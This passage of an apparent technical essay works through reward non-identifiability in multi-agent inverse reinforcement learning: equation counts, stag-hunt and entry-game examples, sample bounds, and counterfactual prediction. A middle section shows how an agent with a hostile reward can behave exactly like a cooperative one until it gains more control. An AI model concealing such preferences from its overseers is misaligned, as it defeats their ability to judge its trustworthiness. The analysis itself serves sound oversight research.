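With two agents, 10 states and 5 actions per agent, each agent's reward has 250 unknowns and only 40 equations to constrain them. This leaves 210 free dimensions, 10 from shaping and 200 from averaging over the partner's actions. A single agent with the same states and actions has 50 unknowns and the same 40 equations, so only the 10 shaping dimensions remain free. Adding one partner raises the undetermined share of the reward from 20% to 84%, even with unlimited data.

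The same count applies to Liu and Lin's smallest example, which has two states and two actions for each side. It has 8 unknown payoffs and 2 equations, which leaves 6 free dimensions. Of these, 2 come from shaping and 4 from averaging.

Freihaut and Ramponi's conference paper counts |S||A||B| rewards against |S||A| conditions, one for each line of the central equation. This agrees with the count above once the |S| unknown values of V are included among the unknowns. Their February 2025 preprint counts both agents together and gives 2|S||A| − 2 equations and (|S||A||B|)² unknowns, or 98 and 62,500 in the example. It subtracts one equation per agent instead of one per agent in every state, and squares the number of rewards instead of doubling it. The correct totals are 80 equations and 500 unknowns. The paper's conclusion that the equations cannot determine the rewards still holds.

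Counting one agent at a time is also more informative, because agent 2's policy ν provides no information about agent 1's reward unless the observer assumes some link between the two rewards. In agent 1's equations, ν appears only as the weights in the average.

The gap widens quickly with more agents. If there are n agents with k actions each, one agent's reward has |S|kⁿ entries, while its policy still supplies only |S|(k − 1) equations. With 10 states and 5 actions:

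| Agents | Unknown rewards per agent | Equations | Free from shaping | Free from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 250 | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 40 | 10 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 40 | 10 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 40 | 10 | 31,200 |

*Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) cites Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler for the same point, that the number of extra restrictions needed to identify rewards grows exponentially with the number of players. It shows that in continuous-time games the number needed is only twice the number of states. Players in continuous time almost never move at the same instant, so each can see what the others have done before it acts. This is further evidence that simultaneous moves are what make rewards hard to identify.

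These totals assume that the reward can be any function of the state and the joint action. Real rewards usually have more structure. For example, the reward of a robot in a team of five may depend only on how many others are lifting, not which ones. The observer must assume such structure, since the record cannot confirm it.

### A stag hunt in which symmetry does the work

An example in Freihaut and Ramponi's preprint seems to contradict this. It uses the same stag hunt, with A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0, but the hunters now play soft best responses. Hunter 1 hunts the stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 89% of the time. From these frequencies and the temperatures, the paper recovers both B − A and D − C, and concludes that strange tables like the one with −10 are no longer possible.

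The frequencies fit temperatures of 2 for hunter 1 and 1 for hunter 2. (The preprint gives 0.5 for hunter 1, which works only as an inverse temperature.) Hunter 1's log-odds of hunting stag are ln(0.78/0.22) ≈ 1.27, so hunting stag must be worth 2 × 1.27 ≈ 2.53 more to it on average. Averaging over the actions of its partner, which hunts stag 89% of the time, gives the first equation below. The same calculation for hunter 2 gives the second.

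- 0.89(A − B) + 0.11(C − D) = 2.53
- 0.78(A − B) + 0.22(C − D) = 2.09

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second leaves A − B = 2.97, and then C − D = −1.03. Allowing for rounding, B − A is −3 and D − C is 1, as in the true game. (The preprint prints the first difference as 3, a slip of sign.)

The solution depends on the observer's assumption that the two hunters have identical rewards, which is why the same A, B, C and D appear in both equations. Without that assumption, each hunter has its own two unknown differences and only one equation to determine them.

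Many other rewards then fit. Hunter 1 might prefer the stag by 2.53 whatever its partner does, or it might be indifferent when its partner hunts stag and prefer the stag by 23 when its partner hunts hare, since 0.11 × 23 = 2.53. The strange table with −10 has the same pattern as this second reward, with A − B = 0 and C − D = 9. Multiplying the table's rewards by a factor of about 2.6 makes them fit hunter 1's behavior exactly, and a factor of about 1.06 does the same for hunter 2's. In the preprint, the table is ruled out only because symmetry requires the same factor for both hunters.

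Symmetry would not have been enough if the temperatures had been equal. With both at 1, each hunter would go after the stag about 94% of the time, so the two equations would be identical and the observer would again have one equation for two unknowns. The observer can solve for both unknowns in this example because the temperatures are known and because one hunter errs more than the other, so each responds to a partner who behaves differently.

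Assuming symmetry may be reasonable for two copies of the same robot, but it is a poor choice for an observer who suspects that one team member wants something different from the rest, because it rules out that difference in advance.

### How much data the estimates need

So far the observer has known the policies and transition probabilities exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi also ask how many samples suffice to estimate the feasible set. They assume that the observer can query a simulator at any state and joint action, which is a more generous arrangement than watching the agents play. Their standard of accuracy is that every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa, such that an equilibrium computed from the estimate leaves no agent able to gain more than ε by deviating in the true game. The number of samples that suffices is of order

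γ² R_max² |S||A||B| / [(1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ_min⁴],

up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ_min is the smallest probability that either agent gives to any action in any state.

Halving the permitted error ε multiplies the bound by 4. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000, because small errors in the estimated transitions accumulate over a longer future. In games with more agents, |A||B| becomes a product over all agents, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, as does the number of unknowns. Freihaut and Ramponi note that learning a Nash equilibrium has the same exponential dependence in the worst case.

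Rare actions make rewards harder to estimate accurately for two reasons. The central equation contains ln μ(a | s), and a small error in a small probability causes a large error in its logarithm. Solving for an individual reward also requires dividing by ν(b | s). If the partner takes an action 1% of the time, the division multiplies any error in the average by 100.

Their bound for deterministic Nash play has no Δ_min term, since one visit to a state is enough to learn what a deterministic agent does there. Agents that err reveal more about their rewards, but measuring their behavior can take far more data, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a robot waits 5% of the time. If its temperature halves while the returns stay the same, it waits only about 0.28% of the time. If waiting was the rarest action in the game, the bound then grows by a factor of about 100,000. (The paper's appendix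 suggests that a small λ helps to keep Δ_min large, but the formula for a soft best response implies the opposite.) Bergerault and colleagues' error bound also depends on the rarest action, and this dependence is exponential in the worst case.

More samples of this data locate the feasible set more precisely but do not make it smaller. In the example with 10 states, the set still has 210 free dimensions per agent when ε reaches zero.

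### Does entropy regularization solve the problem?

Freihaut and Ramponi introduce entropy regularization to resolve the ambiguity of Nash play, arguing that the regularized game has a unique equilibrium. If agents' mistakes follow this model, perhaps little ambiguity remains for the observer.

However, the game of picking the same option showed that there can be several quantal response equilibria when the temperature is low. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a proof that a standard learning process converges to a single equilibrium in any finite game if the temperature is high enough.

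Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, show how far apart the equilibria can be. In their example, two players both gain from picking the same option but disagree about which is better. When player 1's temperature is 1 and player 2's is 2, player 1 picks the first option about 5% of the time. If player 1's temperature rises for a while and then returns to 1, play settles at a different equilibrium, where player 1 picks the first option 99.7% of the time, even though the rewards and temperatures are the same as before.

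Having several equilibria is less of a problem for inference than this suggests, because the true reward satisfies the central equation at each of them. Economists generally do not assume that the equilibrium is unique, only that all their observations come from the same one, a standard condition listed in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*. Nor is uniqueness enough to identify the rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume it and still find individual rewards hard to identify, even when they know how much each agent cares about the others.

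Soft best responses are useful mainly because they reveal magnitudes. From Nash play, the observer of the stag hunt could learn only that A ≥ B. Soft play gives an equation with a number on the right-hand side, which excludes every reward with the wrong average. The number is in units of temperature, so the observer needs to know λ or fix the scale in some other way. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which recovers rewards and temperature together in zero-sum games, fixes the scale by assuming that the overall size of the reward parameters is known.

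Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the benefit by inferring rewards for their matching game 10,000 times, from Nash play and from quantal response play. Rewards inferred from quantal response play correlated much more strongly with the true ones and produced no new deterministic equilibria. This shows that their method tends to infer better rewards from better data. But the data still don't exclude bad rewards, because each player's average reward can be divided among its partner's actions in a way that creates new equilibria, as in the stag hunt without symmetry.

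Entropy regularization cannot undo the averaging, because the temperature appears only on the right-hand side of the central equation. The left-hand side is a weighted sum over the partner's actions at any temperature. Bergerault and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for games in which one side commits to a policy first. They find that even with entropy regularization, one fixed pair of policies cannot identify the exact reward when the corresponding linear system has no unique solution.

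If an observer of the stag hunt knows the temperatures and that the game is symmetric, then A − B = 3 and D − C = 1. The original rewards fit, but so do A = 3, B = 0, C = 10 and D = 11, and the hunters behave identically in the two games. Under the original rewards, both hunters do better hunting stag together than hunting hares, by 3 to 1, whereas under the second set they do better hunting hares, by 11 to 3. They still hunt stag in the second game because neither can bring about the better outcome alone. Yang and colleagues note the same effect in a standard simplification of two-player games, which adds a constant to a player's rewards for each action of its opponent. This leaves the equilibria unchanged but can change which outcome is best for the players.

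## Cooperative and hostile rewards with identical trajectories

An agent's choices can fit the team reward and a hostile reward equally well, even with unlimited data. When the feasible reward set contains both, an observer can't tell from those choices whether the agent is on the team's side.

Most of the examples below are single decisions, so reward equals return and shaping plays no part. The two agents act simultaneously, and the agent in question has a temperature of 1.

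### Three meanings of hostility

A hostile reward falls as the team reward rises. Under the strictest definition, whenever one joint action gives the team more than another, it gives the agent less. A looser definition requires only a negative correlation between the agent's reward and the team's. One can also define hostility by the agent's behavior, as a willingness to lower the team's return when it can.

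Opposed rewards always correlate negatively, however one weights the joint actions, but negatively correlated rewards need not be opposed. Neither property determines how the agent treats the team. Suppose the team earns 8 if the partner works and another 2 if the agent helps:

| Team reward | Agent helps | Agent idles |
|---|---|---|
| Partner works | 10 | 8 |
| Partner slacks | 2 | 0 |

A free rider receives half the team reward, minus 2 for effort when it helps. It therefore gets 3 for helping and 4 for idling in the top row, and −1 and 0 in the bottom row. Its reward has a correlation of 0.88 with the team's, and it benefits from having a hard-working partner. But idling earns it 1 more than helping in both rows, so it tends to idle, even though this lowers the team's reward by 2 each time.

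### The door game: opposed at every joint action

Two robots carry a table towards a wall with two doors, and each steers left or right without seeing the other's choice. The team reward is 1 if they steer the same way. If they steer different ways, the table hits the wall and the team reward is −1. Robot 2 steers left 80% of the time. Robot 1 has either the team reward or a hostile reward that is positive only when the table hits the wall.

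| | Team reward: left | Team reward: right | Hostile reward: left | Hostile reward: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner goes left (80%) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Partner goes right (20%) | −1 | 1 | 7 | −7 |
| Average | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Under the hostile reward, robot 1 averages 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 7 = 0.6 for going left, the same as under the team reward. In both cases left is worth 1.2 more than right, so robot 1 goes left with log-odds of 1.2, or 77% of the time.

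The hostile robot always prefers to hit the wall, but it has to steer before it knows which way its partner is going. A crash matters seven times as much to it when the partner goes right, so it steers to cause a crash in that case, even though the partner rarely goes right. As a result, the robots steer the same way 66% of the time, which takes the table through the door. The team averages 0.32, compared with 0 if robot 1 had steered at random.

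The partner's behavior is also consistent with both of robot 1's possible rewards. Suppose the partner has the team reward. Since robot 1 goes left 77% of the time, left is worth 1.074 more to the partner than right. The partner's log-odds of going left are ln 4 ≈ 1.386, which fits a temperature of 1.074/1.386 ≈ 0.775. The partner's response depends on robot 1's policy, not its reward, so the joint policy is a quantal response equilibrium under either reward.

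That equilibrium is the only one if robot 1 has this hostile reward, but with the team reward there are two more, one in which both robots favor the right-hand door just as strongly and one in which they steer at random. An observer who couldn't predict which equilibrium a cooperative pair would reach should therefore treat the record as slightly better evidence for this hostile reward than for the team reward.

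If the partner goes left with probability p, the hostile reward fits when the 7 in the table is replaced by (3p − 1)/(1 − p). This value is 37 at p = 0.95 and 197 at p = 0.99, so rewards of this kind look less plausible the more predictable the partner is. If the partner never goes right, no opposed reward fits. Because the 7 gives an exact match only at p = 0.8, a partner that goes left at a different rate would make the two rewards distinguishable.

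The construction also needs a game in which the best action for the team depends on what the partner does. If one action were better for the team whatever the partner did, it would be worse on average for an agent with the opposed reward, and the agent's behavior would reveal the opposition.

### The helper game: a partner-only term

In the game with the free rider, helping is always better for the team, so the trajectories would reveal a reward fully opposed to the team's, but they might not reveal one that is only strongly negatively correlated with it.

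| | Team reward: helps | Team reward: idles | Hostile reward: helps | Hostile reward: idles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner works | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| Partner slacks | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The hostile agent's reward is 8 lower when its partner works, and its correlation with the team's reward is −0.88. But helping raises the hostile agent's reward by 2 whether the partner works or slacks, just as it does the team's. The agent helps 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and always if it makes no mistakes. These rates hold for every partner policy, and would hold even if the agent saw its partner's action before choosing its own.

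The two rewards differ by a term that is −18 when the partner works and −2 when it slacks. This term depends only on the partner's action, so it cancels whenever the agent compares its own actions.

Goodwill often adds a term to an agent's reward that depends on other agents' actions but not its own. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, an agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus its altruism weight times the others' intrinsic rewards, and each agent's intrinsic reward depends on its own action. If the agent's intrinsic reward is 2 for helping and the partner's is 8 for working, an altruism weight of 1 gives the team reward, and a weight of −1 gives the hostile reward, apart from a constant of 2. Altruism in this model affects behavior only when an agent's actions influence what happens later, so it has no effect in a single decision.

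The correlation is also a poor guide because it depends on how one weights the joint actions. The figure of −0.88 weights all four equally. Weighting them by how often they occur makes the correlation positive once the partner works more than about 99.3% of the time, because most of the remaining variation then comes from the agent's own helping. The same agent would therefore count as hostile or friendly depending on how often its partner works.

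| Agent | Opposed at every joint action? | Correlation with team reward | Willing to lower the team's return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile robot in the door game | Yes | −0.80 | Yes, if it sees the partner's choice first |
| Hostile agent in the helper game | No | −0.88 | Only if it can influence the partner |
| Free rider | No | 0.88 | Yes |

A decomposition proved in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) helps explain how the two games differ. Every game is the sum of a potential part, which is equivalent to a game of common interest, a harmonic part, which captures conflict, and a nonstrategic part. In a purely nonstrategic game, a player's own strategy has no effect on that player's payoff (*Decomposition of games*, 2019). When a hostile robot plays the door game with a cooperative partner, the harmonic part is a game in which the partner wins 2.5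 from the robot if they match and loses 2.5 to it if they don't. This conflict is strategic, and it goes unnoticed only because it happens to average out against this partner. In the helper game, the harmonic part is zero and the hostility is entirely nonstrategic.

If an agent has k actions, the nonstrategic part of its reward, which depends only on its partners' actions, makes up 1/k of the dimensions of its reward table, however many partners it has. For a robot that can only lift or wait, that is half. Candogan and colleagues show that changing only this part can make the Nash equilibria coincide with the Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

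### Selfish agents that behave like a team

Partner-only terms can also hide the difference between self-interest and team spirit. In an exact potential game, one function φ of the joint action captures every agent's incentives. If any agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward changes by the same amount as φ. Now fix the partner's action b. The difference R1(a, b) − φ(a, b) must be the same for every a, so it depends on b alone:

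R1(a, b) = φ(a, b) + c1(b).

Agent 2's reward is likewise φ plus a function of agent 1's action. Each agent therefore behaves exactly as it would if φ were their shared reward.

The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. With the usual payoffs, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0.

| | Agent 1's reward | φ | Difference |
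|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Only agent 2 defects | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The difference is 3 if agent 2 cooperates and −2 if it defects, whatever agent 1 does. Two selfish prisoners therefore act exactly like two teammates who share the goal of both defecting, and they make the same mistakes equally often. An observer cannot tell from their behavior whether mutual defection is the worst joint outcome for the pair or the best.

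Engineers often use the same fact to train teams, by giving each agent a "difference reward". This is the team reward minus a partner-only term, one that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Subtracting that term leaves the agents' incentives and equilibria unchanged. In the helper game, one could subtract what the team would have earned if the agent had idled. The agent then gets 2 for helping and 0 for idling, so it cooperates as it would under the team reward, even though its own reward doesn't depend on whether its partner works.

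With several states, the same structure has to hold for returns. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows that each agent's expected return in a Markov potential game is a common potential plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies. *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (2023) adds the converse, that any game whose returns split this way is a potential game.

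Checking the states one at a time is not enough to tell whether a game is cooperative or hostile. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game in which agent A gets 2 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, while agent B gets nothing in state 0 and 2 in state 1. Actions don't affect current rewards, so each state taken alone is a trivial potential game. But the state changes when the two actions differ and stays the same when they match. In state 0, A therefore wants to match and B wants to mismatch, and the agents are in pure conflict. In their opposite example, one state is a constant-sum game, but the next state pays each agent what the other has just earned, scaled up to offset discounting, so both agents gain the same amount over the two steps.

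The same complication limits the helper game. Suppose it repeats with γ = 0.9, and helping today makes the partner more likely to work tomorrow. This gives a cooperative agent another reason to help. A hostile agent gains 2 by helping today but loses 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 times the increase in the probability that its partner works tomorrow, so it does better to idle if the increase exceeds about 28 percentage points. With soft best responses, even a smaller increase would distinguish the rewards, because the cooperative agent would help more often and the hostile agent less often. The two agents' behavior therefore matches only if helping doesn't encourage the partner to work.

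Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions under which potential games at every state form a Markov potential game. Either the agents' actions do not affect the next state, or no agent can change the discounted total of its partner-only terms. In *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials*, Mguni, Wu and colleagues (2021) consider these conditions too restrictive and want to cover self-interested agents that route traffic through a network or head for a destination while avoiding each other. They assume instead that a change of state alters every agent's reward by the same amount, which makes the partner-only terms the same in every state. This assumption alone does not guarantee a Markov potential game if the partner behaves differently in different states. In the repeated helper game, the hostile agent's partner-only term is the same in every state, but it still affects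 behavior because the partner works more after receiving help.

### States that play never reaches

Two rewards can also agree in every state the agents visit but differ in the states they never reach. Suppose the crate game has another state, in which robot 1 is alone with the truck. A cooperative robot 1 would guard the truck, while a hostile one would wreck it. If this state occurs only when the partner walks away, and the partner never does, the observed trajectories are consistent with any reward for robot 1 in that state.

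If robot 1 could go to the truck by itself, the fact that it never does would limit how much it could value wrecking the truck. For a robot with the team reward, always lifting is worth about 0.99. If going to the truck takes one step, a robot that otherwise has the team reward will stay with the crate as long as wrecking the truck is worth no more than 0.99/0.9 ≈ 1.10. The observer can therefore rule out a robot that values wrecking the truck much more than a delivery, which is worth 1, but not one that values it slightly more and lifts the crate because that reward comes sooner.

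Soft best responses reduce this problem in principle, because a long enough record then covers every state the agents can reach. At low temperatures, however, the required record may be far longer than any actual one.

Methods that return a single best guess must assign rewards even where the trajectories don't determine them. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a prior centered on zero and argue that it is generally safer to assume no reward in states with little information than to posit incentives there. This default is sensible for an observer who wants to avoid inventing motives, but for one who fears sabotage, it amounts to assuming, without support from the record, that the robot has no particular interest in the truck.

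### When the sign can be inferred

The hostile rewards above could take any values that fit the observed behavior. Suppose instead that the observer knows the team reward T and considers only two possible rewards for the agent, T and −T. The observer can then tell from the agent's behavior which one is correct, unless the agent's choices do not affect the team's return.

Suppose an agent never errs and the same policy is optimal under both T and −T. Against the recorded partner, that policy gives the team both the highest and the lowest return available, so the two are equal and the team's return is the same whatever the agent does. For soft best responses, two rewards can share a policy only if their partner-averaged versions differ by a shaping term. T and −T differ by 2T, so the partner-averaged team reward would itself be a shaping term, and the agent's behavior would again have no effect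 on the team's return. The same argument applies to any positive multiple of −T.

In the door game, robot 1 goes left 77% of the time under the team reward and 23% of the time under its exact negative. About seven observations would typically be enough to reach odds of 100 to 1 between the two rewards. In the helper game, the figures are 88% and 12%, and about three observations would typically be enough. If the partner in the door game steers at random, robot 1's choices can't distinguish the two rewards, because they have no effect on the average team reward and robot 1 therefore steers at random under either one.

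The hostile reward in the helper game is the team reward T with the sign changed only on the partner's contribution. An observer who assumes that the agent's reward is either T or −T therefore rules out this hostile reward before looking at any data.

### Is an agent that always helps hostile?

One could object that the agent in the helper game isn't hostile in any sense that matters. It helps every partner as much as a cooperative agent would. If preferences only summarize choices, as in the economic idea of revealed preference, then there may be no fact about how the agent regards its partner's work, because it cannot choose whether the partner works.

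This description fits the recorded setting but may not hold in a different one. If the agent were given a way to make its partner slack, a hostile agent would gain 8 by using it, while the team would lose 8. A cooperative agent would not use it, and would give up as much as 8 to stop someone else from using it. Anyone deciding how much control to give the agent needs to know which of the two it is, and offering it this option is one of the interventions that could reveal that.

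The −8 may come from something other than malice, such as noise from the partner's work or its drain on a shared battery. An agent with either complaint would also stop its partner if it could, and the team would lose just as much. The reason matters for choosing a remedy, since a quieter partner would help only if noise were the problem, but it doesn't matter for the decision about control.

The definition based on conduct is therefore the most useful, provided one states what the agent can do. In the helper game, the agent is harmless while it controls only its own help, but it would be dangerous if it controlled its partner. Its record is good evidence that it will keep helping, but gives no evidence about what it would do with more power. The hostile robot in the door game would need much less additional power to become dangerous. If it could see which way its partner was steering, it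 would hit the wall about 90% of the time.

### Would simplicity or a prior settle it?

Hostile rewards may seem contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether this preference for simplicity can identify the reward of a single agent of unknown rationality. They describe the agent by a reward and a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the recorded policy. More worryingly, an agent that pursues R competently behaves the same as one that has the reward −R and always acts to minimize it.

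Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Negating both takes very little extra code, so a reward and its negative are about equally simple. The simplest explanations are also useless. Any planner and reward that fit must contain enough information to generate the policy, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few lines of code to the policy gives a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for each recorded action, or a planner that ignores a reward of zero.

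A realistic account of a person needs more than this. For example, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step only informally. The formal results also depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which any favored explanation is very short.

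They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. Assuming soft best responses is one of these, and it excludes agents that systematically defeat their own purposes but allows random slips. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies the milder problem of slips in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player who sees a defection has to decide whether the other player meant it. Inferring the intention helped against opponents that reciprocate, but it hurt against opponents the player could have exploited, and it became fragile when both players did it under heavy noise.

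In games, fixing the planner does not eliminate hostile rewards, and preferring simpler rewards does not help much either. Apart from a constant, both rewards in the helper game give 2 for helping. The team reward adds 8 when the partner works and the hostile reward subtracts 8, so the two are about equally simple. A reward of 2 for helping and nothing else is simpler than both. A strict preference for simplicity would select that reward, which implies no attitude towards the partner.

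The simplicity argument is stronger in the door game, because the hostile reward needs a value of 7 chosen to match the partner's habits. If the observer knows the exact team reward and the temperature in advance, the cooperative hypothesis predicts log-odds of 1.2 with no free parameters, so a match with the observed behavior is evidence for it. But the observer usually doesn't know how much the agent cares about the team reward relative to its temperature. The cooperative hypothesis then also has a free parameter and loses most of its advantage.

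A prior can favor cooperation, but trajectories that are the same under both rewards cannot change it. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses change only if they give the data different probabilities. Suppose 5% of the agents from some workshop have the hostile reward in the helper game and the rest have the team reward. After a million observed decisions to help, the probability that an agent from this workshop is hostile is still 5%. The prior may be well founded, for instance if someone has inspected the workshop, but then all the evidence about the agent's reward comes from the inspection.

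People judge quickly, and with a good deal of agreement, whether one agent is helping another. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) tested a model of how they make these judgments. Twenty adults watched animations of a large and a small agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also move a boulder. The researchers stopped each video at four points, which made 96 clips, and asked participants whether the large agent's goal was the flower, the tree, helping or hindering.

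In their model, an agent with a social goal receives the small agent's expected reward times a weight, minus the cost of its own movements. The weight is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The model starts with equal probabilities for the four goals and computes which is most likely, assuming the large agent chooses by a soft best response. They compared it with a statistical model that they had fitted to the participants' own answers using ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents.

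The two models matched people's judgments similarly well overall, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.77. For distinguishing helping from hindering, however, the correlation was 0.73 for the planning model and 0.44 for the visual-cue model. By the end of the full videos, the planning model's top-ranked goal matched the participants' in 23 of the 24 scenarios, but the two sometimes differed earlier. In one video, the large agent nudged the small one a single step towards the flower and then left for the tree. Participants took this as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because the small agent was so close to the flower that a helper had no need to nudge it.

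Ullman and colleagues measured agreement with human observers and had no true reward against which to check either the model or the observers. Their setup also resembles the case in which the observer considers only T and −T. A helper and a hinderer differ by the sign of one weight, and the large agent's pushes usually made a real difference to the small agent's progress, so behavior should reveal the sign. The four possible answers did not include a large agent that enjoyed pushing things and disliked seeing the small one reach the flower.

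## Predicting behavior after a change: the duopoly entry game

An observer who only wants to predict what agents will do can ignore the ambiguity as long as it does not affect the prediction.

Economists have studied this question closely because they often estimate preferences to forecast the effects of untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data cannot show how drivers would respond to a low one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate the market under other tax rates. Economists model such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models. With logit (Gumbel) shocks, these models have the same choice rule as soft best responses, so results about predictions carry over.

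### Safe and unsafe predictions for a single agent

A counterfactual is what would happen after a specified change. It is identified if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives the exact conditions for identification with a single agent, building on earlier results for particular kinds of change.

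An observer can still predict behavior after a known amount g(s, a) is added to the reward. By Cao and colleagues' formula, every reward that fits a soft policy π is λ ln π(a | s) plus a shaping term. The change adds g(s, a) to each of these rewards and leaves its shaping term as it was. All the fitting rewards therefore give the same prediction, which the observer can compute without knowing the shaping term. The observer does need to know the temperature λ, because an extra 0.25 in reward affects a nearly deterministic agent more than a very random one.

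Predictions about the effect of a percentage change are usually unreliable. Suppose a government pays 20% of a firm's entry cost. An analyst who sees only the firm's choices cannot separate the entry cost from the scrap value, which is what the firm gets for its assets when it leaves the market. If the analyst wrongly sets the scrap value to zero, they have to infer a low or even negative entry cost to explain why the firm enters, and may then get the direction of the subsidy's effect wrong.

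Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only a few changes to the reward are safe whatever the transition probabilities. These are adding known amounts, multiplying the whole reward by a known number, and adding the same constant everywhere, even an unknown one. Removing one of the agent's actions is also safe if the states and the other actions' transitions stay the same.

Changes to the transition probabilities are unsafe except in special cases. Write F_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and pick any action J as a reference. The data link the rewards for the two actions by

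R_a = A_a R_J + known terms, where A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹,

and leave R_J free. Predictions under new transition probabilities agree only if A_a is the same before and after the change for every action. If γ = 0, or if actions never affect the next state, A_a is always the identity matrix and the condition holds automatically. For a single agent, then, this problem arises only when decisions have consequences later.

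Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two models of how US landowners choose between crops and other uses. One set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero, and the other estimated those costs from land prices. The models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a higher cost of replanting crops.

### Two payoff functions for one market

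Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, asked whether adding a known amount is still safe when two agents respond to each other. In their example, two firms decide simultaneously each period whether to be active in a market. The state is which firms were active in the previous period. Both firms have the same payoff function, and the analysis is limited to symmetric equilibria.

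The firms' private shocks are normal rather than logit, which changes only how choice probabilities convert to differences in expected return. An incumbent that stays 84.2% of the time must expect 1.00 more from staying than from leaving. With logit shocks at a temperature of 1, the difference would be 1.67.

A firm's payoff can depend on its own action, its rival's action and the state, which makes sixteen unknown numbers. The equilibrium supplies four choice probabilities. As in the general count, that leaves twelve free dimensions, four from shaping and eight from averaging over the rival's actions. Here are two of the many payoff functions that fit:

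| Active last period | Model 1: inactive | Model 1: active alone | Model 1: both active | Model 2: inactive | Model 2: active alone | Model 2: both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0 | 1 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.506 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 1 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Only this firm | 0.1 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Both firms | 0.1 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.399 |

In Model 1, the true model, a firm earns 1.2 per period as a monopolist and loses 1.2 as a duopolist. It pays 0.2 to enter and gets a scrap value of 0.1 when it leaves. In Model 2, every payoff is zero unless both firms are active, and the other four are chosen to match the observed behavior. These payoffs are economically odd, since an incumbent gets nothing from having the market to itself and 1.51 when a competitor arrives.

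An incumbent whose rival was inactive last period faces entry with probability 0.305. Entry changes the incumbent's payoff from staying from 1.2 to −1.2 in Model 1, and from 0 to 1.51 in Model 2. The average payoff from staying is therefore 0.695 × 1.2 − 0.305 × 1.2 ≈ 0.47 in Model 1 and 0.305 × 1.51 ≈ 0.46 in Model 2.

The small difference that remains is shaping. Averaged over the rival's actions, Model 1 pays 0.1 more than Model 2 for leaving the market, about 0.01 more for staying and about 0.09 less for entering. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are the differences that come from a potential of −0.1 in states where the firm was active last period. (The paper does not state its discount factor, but 0.9 reproduces its choice probabilities.)

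### Raising the entry cost

We now raise the cost of entry by 0.25 in both models. The table gives the probability that a firm is active, first in the data, then after the change if the rival keeps its old policy, and finally in the new equilibrium.

| Active last period | Observed | Rival unchanged, both models | New equilibrium, Model 1 | New equilibrium, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.576 | 0.527 | 0.634 | 0.516 |
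| Only the rival | 0.305 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.243 |
| Only this firm | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.983 | 0.836 |
| Both firms | 0.595 | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.612 |

If the rival keeps its old policy, the firm faces a single-agent problem with a known amount added to its payoffs, so the two models have to agree. Entry falls and incumbents stay more often, because a firm that leaves would have to pay more to return. (The paper attributes the incumbent's greater persistence to a lower risk of a duopoly, but the rival's entry rate is fixed in this comparison.)

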